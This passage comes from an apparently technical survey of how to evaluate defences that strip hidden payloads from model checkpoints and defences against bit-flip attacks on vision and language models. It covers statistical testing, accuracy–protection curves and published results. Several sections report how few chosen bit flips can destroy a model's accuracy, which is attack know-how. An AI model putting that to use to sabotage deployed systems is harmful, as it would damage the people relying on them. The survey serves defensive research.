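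The counts b and c work for exact match but not for F1, which gives partial credit. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, handles F1 and shared passages together:

1. Compute each question's F1 before the modification minus its F1 afterwards.
2. Draw 2,067 passages at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Keep all the questions of each drawn passage and average their differences.
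4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the averages.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95%.

*MedSNIP* (2026) uses this approach to compare medical fact-checking methods. Each draw applies to both methods, so errors they share cancel out. Some testers also resample the questions within each drawn group, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes as more conservative.

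Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and SQuAD's F1 is an average over questions. The clustered formula also works if d is the difference in F1, and it should give an interval similar to the bootstrap's on the full development set. The bootstrap is more useful for results that are not averages, such as the accuracy quotient.

Passages from the same Wikipedia article may also resemble each other. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) therefore resamples whole SQuAD articles, drawing 164 articles in each of 20,000 resamples. The version 1.1 development set has only 48 articles, so an interval based on resampling them is less reliable. But if it is much wider than the passage-based interval, that suggests the passage-based interval is too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals based on the normal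 approximation can fail on small tests, even with a correction for clustering.

To compute a p-value for F1, Kübler and colleagues randomly reverse the signs of the score differences many times and count how often the average loss is at least as large as the measured one. On a test with graded scores, an 8-bit Llama model lost about 1 point. The p-value was 0.0014 with this method but 0.047 when they first converted each score to right or wrong, which discards information. For SQuAD, the tester should reverse the signs of the differences for all questions in a passage together.

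### Random draws as a second source of error

A confidence interval computed over test items covers only the cleaned checkpoint that was tested. If the defence uses random numbers, running it again with a different seed may lose more or less accuracy. Knopov and Shvai separate the error due to the choice of test items from the error due to the random seed for models trained several times, and the same reasoning applies to a defence run several times. Reducing both errors requires a larger test set for the first and more runs of the defence for the second.

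If the loss has a standard deviation s across D draws, a cautious combined standard error is

SE = √( s²/D + SE_items² )

where SE_items comes from averaging each item's difference over the draws. The tester cannot simply treat ten draws on 512 items as 5,120 independent items, because the items stay the same.

Gilkarov and Dubin's ten draws on Llama-3.2-1B illustrate the first term. The 95% interval for the mean F1 loss from their reordering method is −0.06 to 0.22 pp, which is entirely below the 0.5 pp limit, so the method passes for these questions. The mildest random noise fails because its interval, 0.26 to 1.54 pp, extends above the limit. Neither interval includes the error from the choice of questions, because the paper doesn't give the individual answers.

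Variation between random draws can be a larger source of error than the choice of test questions. Singh quantised four models with GPTQ and with AWQ, another 4-bit method, using five random samples of calibration text for each. On MMLU, the standard deviation between samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. In five of eight combinations of model and test, changing the sample changed which method scored higher. The ranking based on all five samples was usually more stable.

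A few draws may be too few to prove anything. Knopov and Shvai revisited a comparison of two training methods that had two runs of each. The scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the comparison had only about a 3% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance of passing would have required 12 runs of each. A defence whose scores vary little between draws needs fewer, so the tester should first run a small pilot to estimate the variance. Knopov and Shvai's experiments suggest planning with a cautious upper estimate of that variance, because the plain estimate often leads to too few runs.

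### Testing several defences or models

A paper that tests seven defences on four models makes 28 comparisons. If none of the defences had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 76%. Non-inferiority tests have a similar problem, because a defence with an unacceptable loss gets several chances to pass.

Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the k p-values, compares the smallest with 5%/k and the next with 5%/(k − 1), and continues until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction, or a less strict alternative, to every pair of models in a comparison, so a user cannot limit the correction to the results they wish to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired formula to a single test of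 whether any of several models differ.

Whether a correction for multiple tests is needed depends on the claim. Claiming that a defence passed on at least one of four models requires a correction. Claiming that it passed on all four does not, because a defence with an unacceptable loss on any model would still have to pass that model's test. The stricter claim is harder to support. If a defence has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it has a 41% chance of passing all four.

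Kübler and colleagues tested an 8-bit variant of Llama whose total loss over six benchmarks was 0.11 pp, which was not significant. On GPQA, however, it got 17 questions wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and corrected only four of the original's errors. The one-sided p-value for GPQA alone is 0.004, which rises to 0.014 in a test that accounts for picking the worst of six results. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of three tests that combine the benchmark results gives a p-value below 0.05, a rule that could wrongly flag up to 15% of undamaged models. A sensible next step would be to repeat the GPQA comparison on new questions.

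### Current guidance on error bars

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, and many defences that passed a non-inferiority test would fail it.

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters, the paired difference with its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores. Singh proposes five requirements for any claim that two models are equivalent: state the margin in advance, run the paired test, report how many answers changed, compare the number of items with the number needed, and release the individual answers. A few thousand answers take up only a few megabytes, and releasing them lets readers apply their own margin or correct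 a mistake in the analysis.

If users will run a language model with random sampling, the tester should do the same and average several answers to each question. Miller advises against lowering the randomness just to narrow the error bars, because this can change the average score and increase the variation between questions. For the programming test HumanEval, Wang estimates that the gap between two typical models must be about 11 pp to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 pp in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging reduces this to 2 to 4 pp.

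## Comparing defences at equal protection

An accuracy score shows how well a model performs after a defence is applied, but not how well the defence protects it. Ranking defences by accuracy alone would put a program that leaves the weights unchanged at or near the top, and would favour real defences tested at their weakest settings.

Foundjem and colleagues measured the accuracy loss from each of their seven defences and how many payload bits were still correct after cleaning. Nearly all the bits were correct before cleaning, and guessing would get 50% right.

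| Defence | Payload bits still correct | Mean accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit flips | 97.3% | 0.01 pp |
| Selective weight perturbation | 90.0% | 0.05 pp |
| Random noise | 68.5% | −0.02 pp |
| Fine-tuning | 54.7% | 0.38 pp |
| GrayShield | 50.3% | −0.10 pp |
| 8-bit quantisation | 50.1% | 0.07 pp |
| Overwriting with one fixed pattern | 50.0% | 0.09 pp |

Random bit flips reduced accuracy less than 8-bit quantisation or fixed-pattern overwriting did, but they left the payload almost intact. Only the last three defences reduce recovery of the payload to the level of guessing, so only those three offer equal protection. The 512-example tests are too small to rank them by accuracy.

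Foundjem and colleagues separate the three defences with another measure, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the overall distribution of weight values has moved. GrayShield's distance was about 25 times smaller than that of fixed-pattern overwriting and 42 times smaller than that of quantisation. But this distance is a poor guide to accuracy. Fine-tuning moved the distribution about 30 times less than GrayShield did, yet had the largest accuracy loss in the table. The distance also ignores which weight has which value, so shuffling all the weights of a layer at random would give a distance of zero even though it would wreck the model.

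### Deciding what counts as removal

Dubin reports that replacing one low-order bit per weight stopped extraction of the hidden file in every test. Random bit flips are a similarly light treatment, but they left 97% of the payload bits correct in Foundjem and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because a program with 3% of its bits wrong will rarely run, and Dubin counted a defence as successful if nobody could extract the working file. His standard is much easier to meet, so his 100% success rate can't be compared directly with a bit count.

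Gilkarov and Dubin used a third scale, the strength of the hidden signal relative to noise, and counted values below 1 as removal. The starting value was between 1.3 and 2.2 for ResNet-50 and between 5.9 and 8.1 for VGG-11, so a defence needs to weaken the signal much less on ResNet-50. A comparison is fair only if it tests every defence against the same payloads in the same networks and uses the same definition of removal.

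When a defence is measured by the percentage of bits that are correct, the target is 50%, not 0%, because reversing every bit would turn 10% correct into 90%. An average can hide failures, since results above and below 50% cancel out. Fixed-pattern overwriting averaged exactly 50.0%, but with a standard deviation of 2.64 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for GrayShield. A paper should therefore report how far each test ended from 50%, as well as the average.

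### Sweeping the strength

Most defences have a strength setting, such as the standard deviation of the noise, the number of bits overwritten or the share of weights pruned. Each setting gives one point on a graph, with payload removal on the horizontal axis and accuracy loss on the vertical axis. Together the points form an accuracy–protection curve. The cost of a defence at a required removal level r is the smallest loss among the settings that reach it:

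cost(r) = min { loss(s) : removal(s) ≥ r }

where s is the strength. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Setting | A: removal | A: accuracy loss | B: removal | B: accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0.02 pp | 70% | 0.10 pp |
| Medium | 60% | 0.15 pp | 99% | 0.20 pp |
| High | 99% | 0.90 pp | 100% | 0.60 pp |

At the low setting, defence A appears to lose a fifth as much accuracy as B. At 99% removal, however, A loses 0.90 percentage points and B loses 0.20. The curves of accuracy loss against removal can also cross, in which case the better defence depends on how much removal the user needs.

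A tester can build the curve as follows:

1. Fix the networks, the payloads, the weights that every defence has to protect and the definition of removal.
2. Choose the required removal level before seeing any results.
3. Run each defence from a setting that does nothing to one that ruins the model, for example by doubling the strength each time.
4. Find the two neighbouring settings between which removal reaches the required level, and test more settings between them.
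5. Pick the mildest setting that reaches the level, using images or questions outside the final test set.
6. Measure accuracy once on the final test set, and measure removal again with new payloads and new random draws.

The last step repeats the removal test because luck can affect the choice of setting there too. A setting that removes the payload 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding in all of 20 trials, so a tester who tries many settings will probably find an unreliable one that passes every trial by luck. To show with 95% confidence that removal succeeds at least 99% of the time, the tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. These trials usually take little compute, because checking for a payload doesn't require running the network on any images.

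Foundjem and colleagues chose GrayShield's strength less carefully. They measured accuracy with payloads at six bit depths, picked 19 bits as the deepest setting that kept accuracy acceptable, and then compared the defences on the same four models. They used one evaluation seed throughout, so they probably chose the depth and calculated the final scores using the same 512 examples. The resulting bias is probably small here because accuracy hardly changed at any depth, but it would matter for a defence whose accuracy falls steeply with depth.

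They also found almost no relationship between payload removal and accuracy loss when they plotted all defences and models together (R² = 0.08). Making a given defence stronger may still reduce accuracy. Pooling methods that reduce accuracy by different amounts can hide that relationship, as can noise from a 512-example test, so each defence needs a separate curve.

### Reordering, pruning and retraining on five ResNets

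Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues trained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on CIFAR-10 and planted payloads of 100, 1,024 and 10,240 bytes. They compared reordering with seven levels of pruning and with retraining for 1, 5, 25 or 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives accuracy quotients, and "removed" means that the treatment destroyed the payload.

| Treatment | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
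|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.00, removed | 1.00, removed | 1.00, removed | 1.00, removed | 1.00, removed |
| 50% pruned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 75% pruned | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76, removed | 0.79, removed | 0.79, removed |
| 90% pruned | 0.43 | 0.14, removed | 0.14, removed | 0.13, removed | 0.13, removed |
| 95% pruned | 0.22 | 0.13, removed | 0.13, removed | 0.13, removed | 0.13, removed |
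| 50 epochs of retraining | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99, removed | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Pruning half the weights kept nearly all the accuracy (a quotient of 0.97 to 1.00) but removed no payload, so this result does not show how much accuracy pruning loses when it works as a defence. Among the settings that removed the payload, reordering gave the highest accuracy on every network.

How much better it is than pruning remains unclear, because Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested no pruning levels between 50% and 75%. On ResNet-50, the mildest effective level could be as low as 52%, with a quotient close to 0.99, or as high as 75%, with a quotient of 0.76. On ResNet-34, the untested gap is between 75% and 90% pruning, and the quotient falls from 0.93 to 0.14 across it. Repeatedly testing the midpoint would narrow the gap. For the three largest networks, three such tests would reduce it from 25 percentage points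 of pruning to about three.

ResNet-18 provides the clearest evidence against pruning. Its payload survived even 95% pruning, which left only 22% of the original accuracy. Testing a finer grid of pruning levels can't help, because most of the accuracy was lost before the payload was removed.

Accuracy doesn't always fall as a treatment gets stronger. When ResNet-50 was retrained, its quotient was 0.97 after one epoch, 0.98 after five, 1.00 after 25 and 0.99 after 50. Only the 50-epoch run removed ResNet-50's payload, and retraining failed on the other four networks at every length. One success in 20 combinations of network and training length could be luck, and repeated runs are needed to measure how reliable it is. If the success is real, retraining lowers ResNet-50's accuracy far less than pruning does, but it needs training data and much more computing time.

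The experiment included three payload sizes, but the results for pruning and retraining give only one outcome per setting and network. Readers therefore can't tell whether the required strength depends on payload size. A removal rate for each size would be more informative.

### Problems with the accuracy quotient

A quotient of 0.13 seems to mean that the network kept some of its ability, but on ten classes it is roughly chance. Guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, so a ruined network has a quotient of

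0.10 / baseline accuracy

This is 0.13 for a 77% baseline and 0.11 for a 93% baseline. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues don't give their baselines, so the exact accuracy corresponding to each quotient is unknown.

The quotient of a ruined model also depends on the number of classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a baseline of 80.84%, it is 0.001. On a two-class task such as judging whether a film review is positive, with a baseline of 92%, it is 0.54. A correction for guessing makes the scale more even:

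corrected quotient = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

Suppose a defence has an ordinary quotient of 0.76. On ImageNet, the corrected value is also 0.76. On the film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the defence lowers accuracy from 92% to 69.9%, so the corrected value is 19.9/42, or 0.47. The same ordinary quotient can therefore mean that a model has lost either about a quarter or more than half of its advantage over guessing.

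Even corrected quotients can't be compared across datasets, because the same error usually lowers accuracy more on a test with many classes. A defence with a quotient of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 may have a lower one on ImageNet.

Rounding also hides small losses. With a baseline of 77%, a quotient printed as 1.00 is consistent with a loss of up to 0.38 percentage points, so the algebra and other experiments are stronger evidence that reordering is harmless than these quotients are. Publishing the accuracy before and after the defence is applied, with the number of test images, avoids all of these problems except the difference between datasets.

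### Costs that an accuracy table omits

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' version of reordering slows the network because it must restore the order of each layer's outputs every time the model runs.

| Network | Slowdown when running | Extra loading time |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 26% | 70 ms |
| ResNet-34 | 35% | 124 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 41% | 146 ms |
| ResNet-101 | 45% | 259 ms |
| ResNet-152 | 48% | 356 ms |

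The loading time hardly matters because users wait for it only once, but the slowdown affects every image. A server that classified 1,000 images per second with ResNet-152 would now classify about 676, so its owner would need almost 50% more machines to do the same work.

Gilkarov and Dubin avoid this slowdown by rearranging the next layer's weights instead. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues considered this option but judged it less secure. They found that shuffling about 25% of the weights was enough to corrupt the payload in their larger networks, while the smaller ones typically needed about 75%. Partial shuffling reduces the slowdown but gives up some protection. Accuracy stays the same at every strength, so the useful curve for this defence plots payload removal against running time.

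Cleaning time deserves less weight, because few users would reject a defence that adds less than a second to a download. Fixed-pattern overwriting took 44 ms per checkpoint and 8-bit quantisation took 882 ms. Foundjem and colleagues set four requirements: removal near chance, stable removal, an accuracy change below 1% and a cleaning time below 500 ms. Only GrayShield met all four. Quantisation failed only the time requirement and would have passed with a one-second limit.

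Quantisation can speed up a model. Dubin cites calculations that run two to four times as fast on suitable hardware. Foundjem and colleagues converted the rounded weights back to 32-bit floats, which loses both the speedup and the smaller file size. A comparison should state whether the user receives the low-precision weights or the 32-bit version.

### Weak comparators

A new defence looks better when it is compared with weak versions of its competitors. The clearest case is pruning, which is normally followed by training to recover accuracy. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that pruning needs this step, but they pruned without it. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested pruning and retraining separately but never one after the other.

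Leaving out recovery training could change the result a great deal. Hooker and colleagues' 70% pruned ResNet-50 models, which had training, lost only 1.66 percentage points on ImageNet, whereas Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' ResNet-50, pruned by 75% without it, lost about a quarter of its accuracy. The datasets and methods differ, but the gap suggests that pruning with recovery training would be a much stronger alternative. The comparison should then account for the training data and computing time it needs, since a user who has only the checkpoint can't do this training.

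Noise also needs tuning. Payloads with error correction can survive small changes to the weights, so removing them may require changes large enough to hurt accuracy. Gilkarov and Dubin's noise tests are consistent with this. They increased the noise's standard deviation tenfold at each step, and the ResNets' accuracy had already fallen to chance one step before the payload was removed, so a finer grid would not have helped on those models. Noise scaled to each layer's weights would make a fairer comparison, because it might remove the payload with less loss of accuracy.

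Foundjem and colleagues call noise unstable because its payload removal varied with a standard deviation of 15.08 percentage points. Their tests covered noise levels that differed by a factor of 100, and this figure also includes a control with no noise. In a second pool, without the control and with half as many combinations of model and payload, the standard deviation was 6.1 points. Much of the apparent instability therefore probably comes from pooling different noise strengths. Plotting a separate point on the curve for each strength would distinguish this effect from instability at a given strength.

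Quantisation also has better and worse versions, because one unusually large weight can make the grid coarser for a whole block. Suppose the largest weight is 1.0 and all the others lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The grid points are 2/256, or about 0.0078, apart, so the other weights are rounded to only 13 values. If each channel has its own grid, the large weight affects only its own channel, and the other channels can use all 256 values. Foundjem and colleagues describe their version as symmetric 8-bit rounding with one scale per weight matrix, so a defence that beats it may not beat a better version.

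### Does 8-bit quantisation lower accuracy?

Gilkarov and Dubin dismiss quantisation as a competing defence because, they say, it "lowers model performance" and requires retraining and expertise, but they never ran it. For the loss of performance, they cite Dubin's 2023 paper, whose results hardly support the claim.

In that paper, 8-bit rounding changed the accuracy of six classifiers by at most 0.04 pp. VGG-19's apparent loss of 4.1 pp probably comes from its mismatched baseline. Dubin also used no training data and did no retraining. He predicts that quantisation will reduce quality further without such data, which may be the source of the later claim, but his measurements don't show this further loss.

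Foundjem and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Quantisation reduced accuracy by 0.07 pp on average in their main comparison and by 0.17 pp in the second pool, which had fewer combinations of model and payload. The tests are too small to distinguish these figures, but both are evidence against a large loss.

Other evidence partly supports Gilkarov and Dubin. PyTorch's 8-bit ResNet-50 scores 0.21 pp below the 32-bit version, perhaps because it also rounds the values that pass between layers. A defender who only wants to clean the file doesn't need to round those values. Small language models can lose more: one of the two 8-bit methods in *LogbQuant* lowered Llama-3.2-1B's MMLU score by about 3 pp, though the other hardly changed it. The accuracy loss therefore depends on the model and the kind of quantisation, and a blanket statement that quantisation lowers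 performance is too strong. The best available estimate of the loss from rounding an ImageNet classifier's weights to 8 bits is below 0.1 pp.

The evidence on protection is also incomplete. Dubin showed that 8-bit rounding removes payloads from low-order bits, as did Foundjem and colleagues. Gilkarov and Dubin worked with payloads that are harder to remove, and they say only that quantisation is presumably effective against them. Running 8-bit rounding on their 55 infected models would show whether it removes these payloads as effectively as reordering does, and the accuracy test would then measure how much accuracy is lost to rounding.

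### Which weights the defence protects

A defence can give strong protection to the weights it changes but leave the rest of the file untouched. Wood and Stringer tested NeuPerm for this on TinyLlama by planting four types of payload in one weight matrix at a time, with 100 trials for each combination of payload type and location. Their own method extends reordering to every weight matrix in the model.

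| Part of the model | Payload removed by NeuPerm | Payload removed by Wood and Stringer's method |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0% | 100% |
| Attention weights | 77% for two payload types, 98% for the other two | 100% |
| Feed-forward layers (between the attention layers) | 100% | 100% |

NeuPerm doesn't reorder the embeddings, so it can't remove anything from them. The failures in the attention weights happen because TinyLlama has only four groups of attention heads per layer, and a random order sometimes leaves groups where they were. Only nine of the 24 possible orders move all four groups. Wood and Stringer fix this by rejecting any order that leaves anything in its old position, which doesn't reduce accuracy in exact arithmetic.

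Averaging the removal rate over the three parts would be misleading. For the two payload types that NeuPerm removed from the attention weights in 77% of trials, the average is 59%, but NeuPerm gives no protection against a payload in the embeddings. The lowest rate is more useful, reported together with the rate for each part.

Coverage also affects the accuracy score. Dubin replaced bits only in convolutional layers, so a small accuracy loss on VGG-16 reflects the protection of only about a tenth of the file. Likewise, Foundjem and colleagues' removal rate applies only to the large encoder matrices. If one defence covers the whole file and another covers half, the tester should extend the narrower one or restrict both to the same weights before comparing their accuracy.

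Extending reordering to more of the model seems to do little extra harm. When Wood and Stringer reordered only the feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.00054. Adding the embeddings raised it to 0.00056. On Mistral-7B it rose more, from 0.00120 to 0.00176, but the share of positions with the same top token fell only from 98.71% to 98.67%. For methods that change the function, such as overwriting or noise, full coverage could do much more harm, especially in the output layer.

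### What a fair comparison should report

Many people fine-tune a checkpoint after downloading it, so they care about its accuracy after their own training. This training could repair small damage, or a cleaned model could be harder to train. None of the five cleaning papers tests this. Wood and Stringer explicitly assume a user who runs the model as it is.

For reordering, theory predicts no effect. Let L(θ) be the training loss for weights θ, and let P be a reordering that preserves the function, so that L(Pθ) = L(θ) for all θ. The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, is then reordered in the same way:

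∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ)

One step of size η from the reordered weights gives

Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

Training a model with reordered weights gives the reordered version of the result from the original weights. The two models therefore stay equivalent throughout training, apart from rounding and random elements such as dropout. No such argument exists for noise, overwriting, pruning or quantisation. For these defences, the tester can fine-tune the original and the cleaned checkpoint on the same data with the same settings, repeat this with several seeds and compare the final scores.

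The table below lists the entries a comparison should include and gives the published results for five defences, none of which needs training data.

| Entry | Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues: reordering | Gilkarov and Dubin: NeuPerm | Wood and Stringer: full reordering | Foundjem and colleagues: GrayShield | Dubin: 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights covered | All convolutional and linear layers | 76–100% in classifiers, 60–72% in Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 77% in BERT-base | Layers not stated |
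| Payload removal | All five networks | All reported tests; 0% in embeddings when Wood and Stringer tested it | 100% in every part tested | 50.3% of bits still correct | No file extractable, except possibly by a stricter measure |
| Accuracy loss at that removal | Quotient of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 | At most 0.002 pp on ImageNet, 0.08 pp F1 on SQuAD | Not measured; 98.75% of top tokens unchanged on TinyLlama | −0.10 pp on 512-example tests | −0.02 to 0.04 pp on six ImageNet classifiers |
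| How the strength was chosen | Full reordering | Full reordering | Full reordering | From accuracy on the same models | Fixed at 8 bits |
| Slowdown when running | 26–48% | None expected | None expected | None expected | Not measured; could be faster |
| Time to clean one file | 70–356 ms | Not reported | Not reported | 54 ms | Not reported |
| Accuracy after later fine-tuning | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

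## Defences against memory corruption: accuracy before and during an attack

A defence against memory corruption has to keep the model accurate while failing hardware or an attacker changes its weights, whereas a cleaning program finishes its work before anyone runs the model. Testing such a defence requires measuring at least clean accuracy with the defence installed and accuracy after a stated amount of corruption, such as 50 flipped bits.

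*BARE-AI* (2026) describes a system that watches for corruption while a model runs and repairs some of the damage. It gives these ImageNet scores for the vision transformer ViT-B:

| Chosen flips | Clean accuracy | After the attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81.2% | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| 100 | 81.2% | 24.9% | 41.8% |

With 50 flips, the attack removes 42.6 pp of accuracy and the repair recovers 14.1 pp, which leaves the model 28.5 pp below its clean accuracy. It would be true to say that the system adds 14 points under attack, or that it detects attacks with 95.9% accuracy, but a reader of either figure might not realise that this gap remains. Clean accuracy alone is as misleading here as it is for cleaning programs.

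### Baselines for retrained and quantised models

Many defences retrain the model or store it in a coarser number format. Suppose the original model scores 93%, the retrained version 83%, and the retrained version under attack 75%. The attack lowers the retrained model's accuracy by 8 percentage points, but compared with the original, accuracy is 10 points lower before any attack and 18 points lower during one. A paper should therefore report scores for both models, each with and without corruption.

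A defence that quantises the model needs one more control, the same quantised model without the rest of the defence. Otherwise, the defence may get credit for protection that comes only from storing weights as 8-bit integers. Flipping one bit can multiply a 32-bit float by an enormous factor, but an 8-bit integer always stays within a fixed range.

A defence that ends with rounding needs a new clean score, even if it is mathematically exact before that step. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) protects language models by rotating each layer's inputs and weights in matching ways. The rotations cancel in exact arithmetic, but the rotated weights must be rounded to 8 bits again, which can change the model's answers.

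### Random and chosen corruption

In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) compared random and chosen sign-bit flips, which turn a weight w into −w, on 48 ImageNet classifiers. In many networks, 100,000 random flips hardly changed accuracy, but 16 networks lost at least half their accuracy. Two flips chosen by their attack, Deep Neural Lesion, reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.4% to about 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

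The paper reports this as a 99.8% reduction relative to accuracy before the attack, which is a loss of 80.2 percentage points. The figure comes from the stronger of two versions of the attack. With the weaker version, two flips left ResNet-50 at 75.1% accuracy.

Two chosen flips also took the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0% on 50 maths questions. After 27 random sign flips it still scored 70%. That drop is only four questions and could be chance, unlike the drop from 39 right answers to none. When Galil and colleagues drew from a more sensitive group of bits, a single random flip left the model at 6%. A paper that reports "random flips" therefore has to state which bits they were drawn from.

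The size of a weight change does not predict the accuracy loss. Overwriting low-order bits in millions of weights can cost nothing, but much larger changes can also be harmless. If r is the typical (root-mean-square) size of a weight, then

expected squared change from setting a weight to zero = r²

expected squared change from swapping it for an unrelated weight = 2r²

NeuPerm moved 80% of ResNet-50's weights without changing its accuracy, even though the reordered file is, by this measure, roughly 1.6 times as far from the original as a file of zeros. Deep Neural Lesion changed only two of about 25 million weights and destroyed the model's accuracy.

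Random tests can't rule out such a worst case. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million sign bits, which form more than 300 trillion pairs. A million random trials would cover about one pair in 330 million, so they would almost certainly miss a small number of fatal pairs.

A few random trials can miss failures that are fairly common. Liu and Chen flipped 0.03% of the eligible bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, in 500 runs, each with a different random seed. Most runs stayed close to normal, but in 26 (5.2%) perplexity rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. A tester who made only ten runs would probably have seen no failure. In some of the failed runs, Liu and Chen traced the collapse to a single bit.

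These rare collapses matter for defences that try to turn chosen flips into random ones. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) adds dummy operations that shift positions in memory, so that an attacker's flips land in unintended places. It justifies this with evidence that random flips rarely affect a model. The protection therefore depends on how the model behaves under random flips, including in its worst runs. With Liu and Chen's own defence, no model failed in the 1,000-trial random tests, which puts the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

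### From 13 flips to a comparison of model types

The danger of flipping chosen bits has been known since at least 2019, when Rakin and colleagues collapsed the ImageNet accuracy of a quantised ResNet-18 by flipping 13. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so the 93 million parameters reported in Raghapur and Stamp's account of this result must be bits, at eight per weight.

Raghapur and Stamp's study, from September 2026, compares four types of model trained to recognise harmful Android apps. Two are classical methods, the support vector machine (SVM), which in its linear form gives each feature one weight, and the hidden Markov model, which uses the probabilities of moving between hidden states. The other two are an LSTM and a plain feed-forward neural network. They rounded all four to 8 bits and flipped chosen bits one at a time.

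Five flips cut the linear SVM's accuracy from 98.7% to 57.4%. The hidden Markov model fell from 91.4% to 79.4% after five flips and to about 57% after 24, while the neural networks declined more gradually. The attacked SVM had probably lost all its ability to tell harmless apps from the rest, because 8,624 of the 15,036 apps in the dataset are harmless and a program that calls every app harmless would also score 57.4%.

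The same SVM tolerated far more flips in its low-order bits. In 32-bit format, its accuracy began to fall only after Raghapur and Stamp flipped more than 20 of these bits in each of its 215 weights, or over 4,300 in total. The two tests used different number formats, but the gap between their results is too large for that to matter much.

Raghapur and Stamp conclude that classical models may be more vulnerable to targeted tampering than neural networks, but this depends on whether one measures the number of bits flipped or their share of the model. The SVM is weaker by number, at five flips against 13 for ResNet-18. However, five flips are 0.3% of the SVM's 1,720 bits, whereas 13 are about 0.00001% of ResNet-18's, so ResNet-18 is much weaker by share. The number matters more for an attacker who can cause only a few flips, while the share matters more for faulty memory in which every bit has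 the same chance of failing.

### Three measures of resistance

Researchers usually summarise an attack test in one of three ways:

- the number of flips needed to push accuracy below a given level
- accuracy at a fixed number of flips
- the area under the curve of accuracy against flips, or the average accuracy over a range of flips

Galil and colleagues use the second and third, expressed as relative losses. If A(0) is clean accuracy and A(k) is accuracy after k flips, then

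relative loss at k flips = (A(0) − A(k)) / A(0)

mean relative loss = (1/N) × Σ relative loss at k flips, for k = 1 to N

The measures can rank the same two models differently. These results, converted to accuracy, come from the weaker version of Deep Neural Lesion:

| Measure | EfficientNet-B4 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy after 5 flips | 81.1% | 47.9% |
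| Accuracy after 10 flips | 1.8% | 38.7% |
| Average accuracy over 1 to 10 flips | 71.7% | 54.8% |
| Flips needed to lose a fifth of clean accuracy | 10 | 3 |
| Flips needed to lose nine tenths of it | 10 | More than 10 |

EfficientNet-B4's accuracy barely changes until the tenth bit flip, which destroys it. The model looks much more resistant than ResNet-50 on average or after five flips, but less resistant after ten. Publishing the whole curve of accuracy against number of flips avoids having to choose between these rankings, much as a strength sweep does for cleaning programs.

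The curve also doesn't always fall. With the stronger version of the attack, six flips left EfficientNet-B1 at 0.2%, but a seventh brought it back to 70.0%. An attacker who is able to make seven flips would stop at six. The fair score for a budget of k flips is therefore the lowest accuracy at any number up to k:

worst accuracy(k) = min A(j), for j ≤ k

Flip counts also can't separate the most robust models if the test stops early. Liu and Chen count the flips needed to push perplexity above 100 and stop after 100 flips. A model whose perplexity is still below the threshold could fail at the next flip or only after thousands more, and its result would be the same either way.

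Readers should also check a paper's summary figures against its full results. For the weaker version of the attack on ResNet-50, Galil and colleagues' paper lists a 99.7% relative loss after eight flips in its comparison with earlier attacks, but 40.8% in its full results for all 48 models. The two sets of results agree at one and five flips, and the paper doesn't explain the difference at eight.

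### PARDEF

*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) proposes PARDEF, a defence with three parts. The first reorders and rescales the network's channels with a secret key, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the weights that matter. The second rounds the weights to 8 bits and stores them with an error-correcting code, which a program decodes once when it loads the file. The third adds slight random noise to the weights while the model runs, and averages five passes for each image, or takes a vote over 25 passes if the two leading classes are close.

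The table gives accuracy in percent. The attacker flipped 75 chosen bits in the convolutional networks and 100 in the two DeiT models, which are vision transformers.

| Dataset | Network | Original, clean | PARDEF, clean | PARDEF, flips in the file | PARDEF, flips after loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 92.88 | 91.24 | 50.16 | 27.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.57 | 91.49 | 51.27 | 28.39 |
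| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 67.02 | 62.12 | 32.69 | 17.17 |
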